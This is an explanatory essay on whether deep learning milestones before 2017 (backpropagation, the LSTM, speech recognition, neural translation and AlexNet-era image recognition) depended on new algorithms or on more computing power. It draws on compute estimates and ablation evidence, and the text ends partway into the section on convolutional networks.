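# Deep learning milestones before 2017: which depended on new algorithms and which on more computing power

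## The question, and four ways to test a milestone

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, which are programs controlled by thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers from examples. Many of the basic methods date from around 1990 or earlier, but most of the results that made deep learning famous came after 2010, when neural networks learned to label photographs, transcribe speech, play Atari games from the screen image and judge positions in Go. Computers became much faster and cheaper in the meantime, so each result raises the question of how much came from a new method and how much from running an old method on better machines.

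Around 2016 the question mattered to people trying to forecast AI. Hardware trends are fairly regular, so they would help predict when future progress would come if past progress had depended mainly on hardware. They would help less if it had depended mainly on new ideas, because nobody has a comparable trend line for those.

A list that Daniel Dewey drew up for his colleague Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, gives a fair picture of the milestones in dispute. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to support a forecast of at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within twenty years. It had four entries:

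- Image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, where programs get five guesses at the content of each photograph, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. A trained human scored 5.1%. The drop in 2012 alone was 9.4 percentage points, against about 3 in a typical year.
- Speech recognition. On a standard set of telephone conversations, transcription error went from about 24% with the older statistical method to about 16% with deep networks, both in 2011, and then to about 8% by 2015.
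- Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat a professional in 8 of 10 games in October 2015 and the top player Lee Sedol in 4 of 5 the following March.
- The spread of deep learning to new tasks. Dewey's examples included a system that reached human-like scores on many Atari games, and attention models, in which a network takes a weighted average of stored items according to how well each matches a query. He also named neural Turing machines and memory networks, two designs that attach an external memory to a network.

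Dewey and Karnofsky chose these examples based on their technical advisers' impressions of what academic researchers had found impressive, significant or surprising. They left out self-driving cars and the quiz-show victory of IBM's Watson, which had impressed outsiders more than researchers. The main advisers were three friends of Karnofsky's, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as relatively junior and not a representative sample. Surprise is also a weak guide to causes, since a sudden jump in computing power can surprise a field as much as a new idea can. Dewey credited the Atari result both to new ideas and to greater investment in research and hardware, and he thought it debatable whether AlphaGo was a leap at all after accounting for the resources behind it. The list also included the remark that decades of hardware improvement had been "a key factor" in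 making deep learning usable.

Two older pieces of work underlie the milestones on the list. One is long short-term memory (LSTM), a network for reading long sequences, and the other is the set of techniques that made networks of many layers trainable. Together with image recognition, external memory and attention, Atari, and Go, they make six cases with enough published evidence to examine.

In all six, "compute" means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. An algorithmic advance is a change of method that gives a better result from the same compute and data, or a result that more compute alone did not give. A compute advance is a better result that comes from using more compute with essentially the same method.

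### What a network is and how it learns

A neural network consists of layers of units that each do a simple calculation. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, are adjustable numbers that together determine what the network computes.

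Training sets the weights automatically, using examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a small picture of a handwritten digit, with the output the designers want, such as "7". Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs come close to the wanted ones.

The usual rule for changing them is gradient descent. Let E be the network's error on an example, a single number that grows as the output departs from the target. For any weight w, the derivative ∂E/∂w gives the rate at which the error changes as w increases. The training program replaces w with

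w − η × ∂E/∂w

where η is a small step size. It does this for every weight, then moves on to the next example or batch of examples, usually going through the whole collection many times.

The hard part is computing the derivatives. One way is to change a single weight slightly, run the network again and measure how the error changes, but a network of 10,000 weights would need 10,000 extra runs for each example. Backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. This pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so in this example it reduces the computation by a factor of about 5,000. Backpropagation is itself a clear case of an algorithmic advance, since it produces the same derivatives with far less arithmetic.

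### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. In a fully connected network, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, the count is simple. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, sets it out. On the forward run each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward sweep does two jobs of about the same size in each layer: it finds the derivative for each weight, and it finds the error to pass down to the layer below. That adds 4. Hence:

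training compute ≈ 6 × weights × examples × passes

The 6 is a rule of thumb. The first layer needs less computation because it has no layer below it to pass an error to. A network that updates its weights after every example needs more, because the computation for the updates is no longer negligible. Epoch AI estimates that the backward pass in that case takes three times as much computation as the forward pass, which would turn the 6 into an 8.

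Take a network with 10,000 weights, 7,000 training examples and 20 passes, which is about the size of a serious digit-reading experiment at the end of the 1980s. The product is 6 × 10,000 × 7,000 × 20, or 8.4 billion operations. At one million operations per second, roughly the range of a workstation of that time, training takes 8,400 seconds, or two hours and twenty minutes. At one trillion operations per second it takes 8.4 thousandths of a second. (In practice a network this small could not keep such a fast machine busy, and the real time would be longer.)

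Old machines could therefore run small experiments, but not large ones. Training AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 drop in ImageNet error, took about 470 million billion operations, according to *AI and Compute* (2018), published by the AI company OpenAI. A machine doing a million operations per second would need nearly 15,000 years. OpenAI multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes by the operations per image, then checked the result using the training time and hardware speed. AlexNet trained for between five and six days on two graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved a third of their peak, which is OpenAI's usual assumption, the total is about 500 million billion, which is close agreement for this kind of estimate.

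The rule of 6 per weight does not hold for convolutional networks. They apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image or board, so each weight is used in many multiplications for a single example. In the network from OpenAI's worked count for the Atari system, the first layer has about 3,000 weights and applies them at 400 positions, which takes 1.2 million multiply-and-add steps. The second layer applies about 8,000 weights at 81 positions. The third is fully connected and uses each of its roughly 660,000 weights once, so it requires exactly the same amount of arithmetic as the second, although it has 81 times as many weights. For such networks, Epoch AI's guide recommends counting connections instead of weights. Convolution reduces the number of weights, and the data needed to fit them, far more than it reduces compute, so convolutional networks have an unusually high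 need for fast hardware relative to their size.

### Hardware from the 1980s to 2016

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) collected several long-run series. In economist William Nordhaus's series, performance per dollar grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. The combined evidence shows tenfold growth about every four years over the quarter century to 2015. Growth then slowed, though by how much depends on the measure. AI Impacts found a tenfold increase every 10 to 16 years for the cheapest hardware from about 2011, while Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, implies a tenfold increase about every eight years.

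Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training one network with 64 processors at once, believing this would open up more interesting problems. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) judged that about a million times more computing power had been needed, and that computers that powerful began to appear around 2008. At a tenfold improvement every four years, general price-performance would have risen about 30,000-fold over those eighteen years. Graphics processors supplied roughly the remaining factor of thirty.

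A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Manufacturers designed it for drawing images, but the same circuits suit neural networks, which mostly multiply and add large blocks of numbers. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on a GPU nearly twenty times faster than before. Dave Steinkraus's group made the case for using GPUs in large-scale machine learning in 2005, and Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues trained convolutional networks on them in 2006. By 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues had reported speed-ups of as much as 72.6 times over the best version for an ordinary processor. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes GPU training of large models as common by 2010, whereas OpenAI describes it as uncommon before 2012. The few early examples fit OpenAI's description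 better, but they show that the technique was available years before AlexNet. Software was part of the obstacle to wider use, since CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs to do general calculation, did not exist until 2007.

The amount of compute a system gets depends on how fast its chips are, how many its makers use, and for how long. OpenAI and Sevilla's group both estimated the total for well-known systems and got different results.

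| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | older headline results | 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years |
| OpenAI | compute-heavy results | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952 to 2010 | 21 months (17 to 29) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 20 milestone systems | 2010 to 2016 | 5.3 months (3.9 to 8.5) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |

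When Sevilla's group restricted its data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, it got 3.7 months, close to the 3.4-month figure. The slower figures come from including later years and from treating very large corporate projects, beginning with AlphaGo, as a separate trend two to three orders of magnitude above the rest. That separation is open to question, because the group picked out the large systems by eye, then set a statistical threshold to match, and says it is not confident in the distinction.

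Both estimates support the conclusion that training compute grew faster than the hardware trend after about 2010. On the trend line Sevilla and colleagues fitted for 2010 to 2016, compute per system grew about 5,000-fold. GPU price-performance doubled every two and a half years, which accounts for a factor of five to six. The remaining factor of roughly 1,000 has to come from moving work onto GPUs, using more of them at once, training for longer and spending more. OpenAI also concluded that the main driver was researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. A forecaster in 2010 who extrapolated Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years, would have missed most of this growth.

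These curves describe systems that used a lot of compute, or at least famous ones, but many influential methods needed very little. OpenAI listed several, including the variational autoencoder of December 2013, a method for learning to generate new data, which took less than a thousandth of AlexNet's compute. Methods also improved as compute grew. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that improvements in image-recognition algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months.

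### Four tests

The simplest evidence about a milestone is the delay between the publication of its method and the result. A long delay suggests that the method was not enough by itself. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross's answer to the website Edge's annual question for 2016, applies this test to six famous results. Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov used a search algorithm that was fourteen years old. GoogLeNet's near-human image classification in 2014 came twenty-five years after the convolutional network, and DeepMind's Atari result came twenty-three years after Q-learning, the method it built on. The average delay was about eighteen years, but results came less than three years, on average, after the release of the key dataset. Wissner-Gross concluded that data had probably held the field back more than algorithms had.

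The numbers show that something besides the original idea was missing, but not what it was. Computers got faster during the same eighteen years, and the essay doesn't list computing power. It also dates each algorithm from its earliest ancestor and calls the version that succeeded a "variant", though the changes in that version may have been the decisive step. A list of celebrated successes based on old ideas also can't show how many methods worked as soon as someone thought of them.

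Running an old method on new hardware is a more direct test. If the method reaches the milestone essentially unchanged, the milestone was a compute advance. The reverse experiment runs a new method on old hardware. If the new method already beats the old one there, it is an algorithmic advance that did not depend on later machines. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both experiments in a neighbouring field. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 Pentium III and on a 2019 Xeon server, with 200 problems and a limit of 900 seconds for each. The best solver of each generation solved the following numbers of problems.

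| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996 to 2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Solvers of 2016 to 2019 | 106 | 195 |

New software on the old machine solved 106 problems, and old software on the new machine solved 93, a modest win for algorithms. New software on the new machine solved 195. Starting from 73, twenty years of hardware alone added 20 problems and twenty years of software alone added 33, but the two together added 122, so more than half of the total gain required both. The individual solvers also differed widely. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 problems to only 76 on the newer machine, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. One has to run an old method on faster hardware to find out whether it can use the extra speed.

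Both experiments can mislead. An old method may fail on a new machine only because nobody retuned it, and a new method may fail on an old machine because its advantage appears only at large scale. The choice of problems also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues rejected many recent SAT problems because they were too big to run on the 1999 computer, and they excluded solvers that use many processors in parallel, which probably understates what new hardware and new software can do together. For neural networks, the old-hardware test can also be done on paper, by dividing a method's compute by the speed of an earlier machine. The variational autoencoder passes easily, since its training would take less than six days at a billion operations per second, a thousandth of the rate of AlexNet's two GPUs. But as Sevilla and colleagues point out, published counts cover only the final training run.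 Researchers usually train a system many times before they settle on a design, so a machine fast enough to run a method once may still have been too slow for anyone to discover it.

The fourth test is ablation at fixed compute. The experimenter takes a finished system, removes or reverts one component, trains it again with the same amount of arithmetic and measures what is lost. Because both versions use the same hardware, the difference comes from the method. This is the cleanest of the four tests, but the result holds only for that scale and that combination of parts. One also cannot add up the losses from several ablations and treat them as shares of the total improvement, because when components depend on one another, the same gain is counted more than once. In the SAT figures, going back to the old software on the 2019 computer loses 102 problems, and going back to the old hardware with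 the new software loses 89. Those losses add up to 191, but the whole improvement was only 122.

Data complicates all of these comparisons. OpenAI counts it as a third input to progress, alongside algorithms and compute, and includes interactive environments such as games as well as labelled examples. Data also affects compute, because under the formula above, training on twice as many examples for the same number of passes takes twice the arithmetic. Training a 1989 network on a 2012 computer with 2012 data changes both the hardware and the data. A clean test has to hold the dataset fixed, but for many historical systems the original dataset no longer exists.

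In a 2016 study of AI forecasting for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser doubted that hardware and software could be separated cleanly enough to divide credit between them. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck for advanced AI. But he noted that people often attributed deep learning's recent progress to how well certain algorithms fitted GPUs, chips built for other purposes, and he asked what fraction of that credit should go to hardware. For example, the code that maps a convolutional network onto a GPU changes neither the learning rule nor the chip's speed, but the network can't use that speed without it. We can still ask whether an old method would have reached a milestone with more compute, or whether a new one would have worked with less. Those questions can have definite answers even when there is no definite percentage split between hardware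 and software.

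## Backpropagation over long time spans: the LSTM, 1991 to 2016

In speech and text, one item often depends on another that came much earlier. A recurrent network reads such a sequence one step at a time and combines each new input with its own state from the step before, so in principle it can carry information forward indefinitely. But researchers around 1990 could train these networks only when the relevant inputs were a few steps apart. Sepp Hochreiter explained the failure in a 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. In 1997 he and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published the LSTM, a network that could connect inputs a thousand steps apart. An LSTM did not set the record on a standard speech test until 2013, and Google's LSTM translation system followed in 2016, but these later results had different causes from the 1997 one.

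### Why the error signal vanishes or explodes

A simple recurrent network computes its state h at step t as

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

where x_t is the input, W and U are tables of weights, and f is a function that squashes any number into a fixed range. The same W and U apply at every step.

Backpropagation through time is the standard way to train a recurrent network. The training program runs the network over the whole sequence and treats that run as a deep network with one layer per step, so a sequence of 100 steps becomes 100 layers that share their weights. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the error signal from the last step back to the first, and the program adds up each weight's gradients over all the steps.

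Every step multiplies the signal by some factor. For a single unit connected to itself, the factor is the recurrent weight times the slope of f at that point. A factor of 0.9 at every step shrinks the signal to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes it about 13,800 times larger. Only a factor very close to 1 keeps the signal usable, and ordinary training does not keep it there.

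For the logistic function, the usual choice of f at the time, the slope is never more than 0.25, so any weight smaller than 4 in absolute value gives a factor below 1. With a weight of 1, less than a millionth of the signal is left after ten steps. A real network has many units, and the error travels along many paths whose contributions can add up or cancel. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that in general the signal must vanish if U stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ. Here γ is the steepest slope of f, which is 0.25 for the logistic function and 1 for tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. The signal can explode only if U stretches some vector by more than 1/γ, but such a stretch does not guarantee an explosion.

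The obvious fixes for vanishing gradients, larger weights and a larger step size, don't work. Hochreiter points out in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that larger weights push logistic units towards the flat ends of their curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A larger step size magnifies the corrections from recent and distant inputs equally, so the recent ones still outweigh the distant ones. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi published a very similar analysis in 1994, describing a trade-off between holding information for a long time and learning efficiently by gradient descent.

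Faster computers would not have helped much. As a rough approximation, training time can be treated as inversely proportional to the signal's strength. If the signal is multiplied by 0.25 at each step, each extra step of delay quadruples the training time. A tenfold faster machine, about four years of progress at the time, then allows fewer than two extra steps, and the millionfold increase that Jeff Dean thought deep learning had needed allows about ten. If the factor is 0.9 instead, a tenfold speed-up allows about 22 extra steps.

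### The LSTM cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, started from the requirement that the factor should equal 1. They built each memory cell around a unit that adds to its old content instead of recomputing it:

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t × z_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

Here c_t is the content of the cell and h_t is its output. The candidate value z_t is a squashed weighted sum of the current input and the network's previous outputs. The input gate i_t and the output gate o_t are also functions of weighted sums of these, each with its own weights, and they take values between 0 and 1. (The 1997 paper used slightly different squashing functions from tanh.)

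Because c_{t−1} enters the sum unchanged, a small change in the old content produces an equal change in the new content. The derivative along this route is exactly 1 at each step, so it is still 1 after 1,000 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called the loop the "constant error carrousel".

In an adding unit without gates, the same incoming weight has to let the relevant input in and keep hundreds of irrelevant ones out, so training pushes the weight in opposite directions. The input gate removes this conflict by opening for some inputs and closing for others. The output gate similarly keeps stored content from disturbing the rest of the network before it is needed.

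The gates also depend on earlier outputs, which gives the error signal other routes back in time. The 1997 training procedure cuts off those routes, so an error that leaves a cell adjusts the weights leading into the cell and goes no further. This makes the guarantee of a constant signal exact. When Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left the routes open in a few experiments, they found no significant difference. The arithmetic per step grows in proportion to the number of weights, as in ordinary backpropagation through time. Replacing every ordinary unit with a gated cell can multiply the number of weights by as much as nine, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compared networks of similar size.

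The original cell could add to its content but had no way to clear it. That was harmless as long as the program reset the network after each sequence. On an unbroken stream of input, however, the content could grow until the network stopped working. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added a third gate, the forget gate f_t, which multiplies the old content:

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × z_t

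On continuous streams made from standard benchmark tasks, every existing algorithm failed, including the original LSTM, but the LSTM with forget gates succeeded. With forget gates, the error signal passing back along the cell is multiplied at each step by the gate's value, f_t, instead of by 1. If f_t stays at 0.99, 37% of the signal survives 100 steps, while at 0.9 the signal vanishes again. But the network learns when to hold the gate near 1 and when to let it drop. The version with forget gates became the standard LSTM.

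### The 1997 experiments

All the tests in the 1997 paper were artificial. In the one with the longest delay, the network received one of two marker symbols near the start, then about a thousand random distractors, and finally a trigger, after which it had to output the marker. The training data contained no short sequences to make learning easier.

| Task | Shortest delay, in steps | Weights | Training sequences needed |
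|---|---|---|---|
| Predict strings from a small grammar | 9 | 264 to 276 | 8,440 to 39,740 |
| Recall the first symbol of a fixed sequence | 100 | 10,504 | 5,040 |
| Recall a marker after random distractors | 50 to 1,000 | 364 to 6,064 | 30,000 to 49,000 |
| Classify a sequence from noisy targets | 100 | 102 | 269,650 to 565,640 |
| Add two marked numbers | 50 to 500 | 93 | 74,000 to 853,000 |
| Multiply two marked numbers | 50 | 93 | 482,000 to 1,273,000 |
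| Report the order of two or three symbols | 24 to 40 | 156 to 308 | 31,390 to 571,100 |

The experiment in the second row compared the LSTM directly with two older methods. Backpropagation through time, applied to a network with 10,404 weights, failed in every trial after 5 million sequences. Real-time recurrent learning succeeded in 78% of trials when the delay was 4 steps and in none when it was 10. The LSTM succeeded in every trial at 100 steps, with about a thousandth of the sequences the other two had used in their failed trials. In the distractor task, a twentyfold increase in the delay raised the number of training sequences by only about 60%, though each sequence was also longer and the network larger.

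One earlier method, Schmidhuber's neural sequence chunker from the early 1990s, did compete with the LSTM. It trains one network to predict the next input and passes only the inputs that network fails to predict to a second network, which therefore has a shorter sequence to handle. The chunker solved the 100-step task in a third of the trials. It failed when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber replaced the predictable middle of the sequence with random symbols, because the sequence could no longer be compressed.

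Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed most of these tasks themselves, which is a reason for some caution, but they were also unusually critical of the existing benchmarks. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* showed that picking weights at random until a network worked could solve several of the problems used to promote earlier algorithms faster than those algorithms did. In the 1997 paper, they admitted that guessing also beat the LSTM on one of those older problems, then made the problem harder until guessing failed. They also listed limits of their method. For instance, their training procedure could not easily learn to detect whether two widely separated bits differed, because remembering only one of the bits does not reduce the error. They had not yet tried the network on any real-world data.

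### From toy tasks to speech

According to *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (Bengio, Boulanger-Lewandowski and Pascanu, 2012), there had been relatively little research on recurrent networks for more than a decade. Schmidhuber's group was an exception. By Schmidhuber's account in *Deep Learning* (2019), its members published a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sequence both forwards and backwards, in 2005, and a training method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) in 2006. CTC lets a network learn from a plain transcript, without labels for when each sound occurs. In 2009 LSTMs trained this way won three handwriting-recognition competitions.

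The usual speech test was TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences with 3,696 training utterances. Systems have to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and the error rate is based on the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output. In *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008), a bidirectional LSTM with CTC had an error rate of 24.6%, about level with the best conventional system at 24.4%.

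Five years later, *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, Mohamed and Hinton, 2013) reported a phoneme error rate of 17.7% on the same collection, the best result recorded until then. The network had 4.3 million weights in three bidirectional layers, plus a part that predicted each phoneme from the ones before it. The paper does not report the hardware or the training time.

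The paper compares four networks with roughly 3.8 million weights each. A three-layer network of ordinary tanh units had an error of 37.6%, and a three-layer bidirectional LSTM had 18.6%. An LSTM with a single wide layer had 23.0%, and a three-layer LSTM that read in only one direction had 19.6%. At this size, the type of cell and the number of layers both mattered a lot, and reading in both directions mattered a little. Adding weights helped mainly when they formed extra layers. Going from 0.8 to 3.8 million weights lowered the error by 0.9 points when the single layer was widened, and by 5.3 points when the network grew from one layer to three.

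The real gap between tanh and LSTM is probably smaller, though. Graves and colleagues added random noise to the weights of most networks during training to improve their performance on new data, but the tanh network failed to learn with noise, so they trained it without. They also ran each experiment only once. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, found a smaller gap on the same recordings using a different measure, the share of short sound frames mislabeled. With five bidirectional layers, tanh networks mislabeled 34.8% of frames and LSTMs 29.1%.

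The size of TIMIT also limited how much further hardware could help. In *Recurrent DNNs and its Ensembles on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task*, Vaněk, Michálek and Psutka (2018) reported an average phone error rate of 14.84%, the best result they knew of, which required combining several recurrent networks.

### Translation in 2014 and 2016

Translation needed much larger networks. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used two LSTMs of four layers each. The first converted the English sentence into a state of 8,000 numbers, and the second started from that state and produced the French sentence one word at a time. Together they had 384 million weights, and training on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs.

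BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A combination of five of these networks scored 34.8, and the best system on that test scored 37.0. A phrase-based system, the standard approach at the time, scored 33.3 by translating fragments of a sentence and piecing them together.

Sutskever and colleagues called their method a "straightforward application" of the LSTM, but its success depended on feeding in the English words in reverse order, which raised a single network's score from 26.2 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first English words right next to the first French ones, so training can begin with short delays. It requires no extra compute. Combining five networks added about four points to the score of one, so without reversal the combination would probably have reached about 30, short of the phrase-based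 system. The gain from reversal also suggests that the LSTM's memory, though reliable in the 1997 tests, still worked better on real text when the delays were short.

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, scaled the design up to eight layers on each side, with 1,024 cells per layer, and trained it on 36 million sentence pairs. Training one network took about six days on 96 GPUs. A single network scored 38.95 on the same English-to-French test, and eight networks, combined after a further stage of training, scored 41.16. In human ratings on Google's own data, the new system reduced errors by about 60% compared with the phrase-based system Google was using.

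Training a single network took 80 GPU-days in 2014 and 576 in 2016, on newer chips and with three times the data. The 2016 system also used attention, so it no longer had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-size state. It split rare words into pieces, which added about one point over whole words, and a better rule for choosing among candidate translations added another 1.1 on a development set. Plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight, so the larger network also needed residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Wu and colleagues did not test the 2014 design on the 2016 hardware, so we can't tell how much of the eight-point gain for a single network came from compute.

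### Why extra chips help less than expected

An LSTM has to process a sentence one word at a time, because its gates need the output from the previous word. A sentence of 50 words therefore takes 50 successive steps, however many chips are available. A convolutional network, by contrast, can process every position of an image at once.

Engineers found other computations to run in parallel. A GPU can multiply many weights at once within a step and process many sentences side by side. Sutskever and colleagues used batches of 128 sentences, and doubled their speed by grouping sentences of similar length so that long sentences did not hold up batches of mostly short ones. They also put each layer on its own GPU, so that one layer could process a word while the layer below processed the next. Eight GPUs handled 6,300 words per second, 3.7 times as many as the 1,700 handled by one. On one GPU,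 the training run would have taken about a month.

At Google the same constraint affected the design of the network. Wu and colleagues let only the bottom layer read in both directions. If every layer had done so, each would have had to wait for both passes of the layer below to finish, and the encoder could have used only two GPUs at a time. They used 96 GPUs by training twelve copies of the network at once, each split across eight GPUs. When producing translations, a GPU took 3,028 seconds to translate a test set, compared with 1,322 for a pair of ordinary processors and 384 for Google's own chip for neural networks. The GPU was slower partly because data had to move between it and the processor at every step.

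### Could another method have done the same?

The LSTM would deserve less credit for the progress if much simpler methods could also learn over long delays, though the progress might still have come from new algorithms. Three candidates for such simpler methods appeared between 2011 and 2015.

James Martens and Ilya Sutskever trained conventional recurrent networks in 2011 with Hessian-free optimisation, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. The method can make progress in a direction where the slope is tiny if the curvature is even smaller. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the results were impressive, but the method needs large batches of examples and is hard to implement. Later work got similar results from ordinary gradient descent with carefully chosen starting weights and gradient clipping.

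Clipping deals with exploding gradients by scaling any gradient whose overall size exceeds a threshold down to that threshold, while keeping its direction. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016), a review, credits the technique with making it possible to train recurrent networks on large datasets with simple tools. Clipping does not help with vanishing gradients. Pascanu and colleagues found that it was not enough on its own for sequences longer than 20 steps, and they combined it with a penalty that discourages the gradient from vanishing. In practice, clipping was mostly used with the LSTM rather than instead of it. Sutskever and colleagues clipped the gradients of their LSTMs because these can still explode.

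The LSTM's simplest and most serious rival was an ordinary recurrent network whose units replace negative numbers with zero. Le and colleagues set its initial recurrent weights so that each unit copied its own previous value. The backward factor therefore starts at 1, as in an LSTM cell. They compared this network with LSTMs that had the same number of units and so about four times as many weights. Both learned to add two marked numbers in sequences of 300 steps. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time, over 784 steps, the simple network had an error of 3% and the LSTM 34%. In a large test of predicting the next word, where a lower score is better, the LSTM scored 68.8, the simple network 69.4 and a conventional tanh network 71.8.

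Le and colleagues did little to tune their LSTMs and said that better tuning might change the results. Their own method also looks fragile. In *Improving performance of recurrent neural network with relu nonlinearity* (2015), a network with this starting point recognised actions in video with 67% accuracy at one step size and 56.6% at another, while an LSTM reached 78.5%. Still, the digit result shows that gates aren't strictly necessary for long delays. Both methods have a backward factor near 1, which was the lesson of the 1991 analysis.

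The gains between 2000 and 2016 did not come from a better LSTM cell. In 2015 Klaus Greff and colleagues compared eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, and none was significantly better than the standard cell, whose most important parts were the forget gate and the squashing of the output. The same year, Rafal Jozefowicz, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever searched through more than ten thousand designs and found one that beat the LSTM on some tasks but not on all.

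In 2024, Maximilian Beck and colleagues in Hochreiter's group introduced xLSTM to test how far the LSTM could go on modern hardware. It includes a cell that stores a matrix instead of a single number and whose gates no longer depend on the previous output, so a GPU can process all positions of a training text in parallel. In 2025 the group trained a version with 7 billion weights and reported in a scaling study that xLSTM compared well, especially on long texts, with the Transformer, the attention-based design that had largely replaced LSTMs in language processing. In 2024, Leo Feng and colleagues removed the same dependence on previous output from a simplified LSTM. Both projects had to give up the step-by-step gating of the 1997 design before they could make full use of the hardware.

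### The four tests applied

The speech record came sixteen years after the LSTM paper, and the first large translation result came seventeen years after it. One can estimate how much of this delay was due to hardware by calculating how long each result would have taken on a 1997 machine. A 1989 workstation performed a million operations per second, so at a tenfold improvement every four years, a 1997 machine would perform about 100 million.

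| Result | Estimated operations | Time on a 1997 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Recall after 1,000 steps (1997) | 1.8 trillion | 5 hours |
| Three-layer speech network with 18.6% error (2013) | 3 million billion | 1 year |
| One translation network (2014) | 2,200 million billion | 700 years |

These figures are rough because they assume six operations per weight. The speech estimate also assumes three-second utterances with 100 sound frames per second. The translation estimate leaves out 240 million of the 384 million weights because they form a table that the program only uses to look up words. The total is still more than four times AlexNet's compute.

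Learning over long delays depended on a new algorithm more than on computing power. The LSTM worked on the hardware of the 1990s, while conventional methods had failed with networks of nearly the same size and about a thousand times as much training. In 2015, Le and colleagues tried conventional tanh networks on Google's machines with 36 combinations of step size and clipping threshold, and none solved the adding problem at 200 steps.

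Translation depended much more on compute. Schmidhuber, who had good reason to stress the original idea, wrote that computing still had to become 1,000 times cheaper after the early 2000s before LSTMs could take over translation. The estimate of 700 years supports that view, as does the fact that the 2014 system used essentially the same cell as in 2000. More compute was not enough, though. The 2014 system probably had to reverse its input to beat the phrase-based system, and the networks also needed millions of translated sentences.

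Speech recognition is an intermediate case. The final training run would have taken about five weeks on a single machine in 2001, so a well-equipped laboratory could have managed it more than a decade before anyone did. But CTC did not yet exist, and nobody had shown that stacking LSTM layers would help so much with speech. Graves and colleagues trained nine networks to test this, which would have taken most of a year of computing at 2001 speeds.

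## Convolutional networks for images, 1989 to 2012

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had the same basic design as a network that read handwritten zip codes in 1989. Training took three days in 1989 and five to six days in 2012, but AlexNet's training involved several million times as much arithmetic. By 2012 there were also new training methods and a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Researchers have since varied several of these factors separately, so the evidence about what each contributed is better for image recognition than for speech or translation.

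### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each connection between a pixel and a unit. If it learns to detect a vertical stroke on the left of an image, it must learn separately to detect the same stroke on the right. A convolutional layer avoids this by applying the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image.

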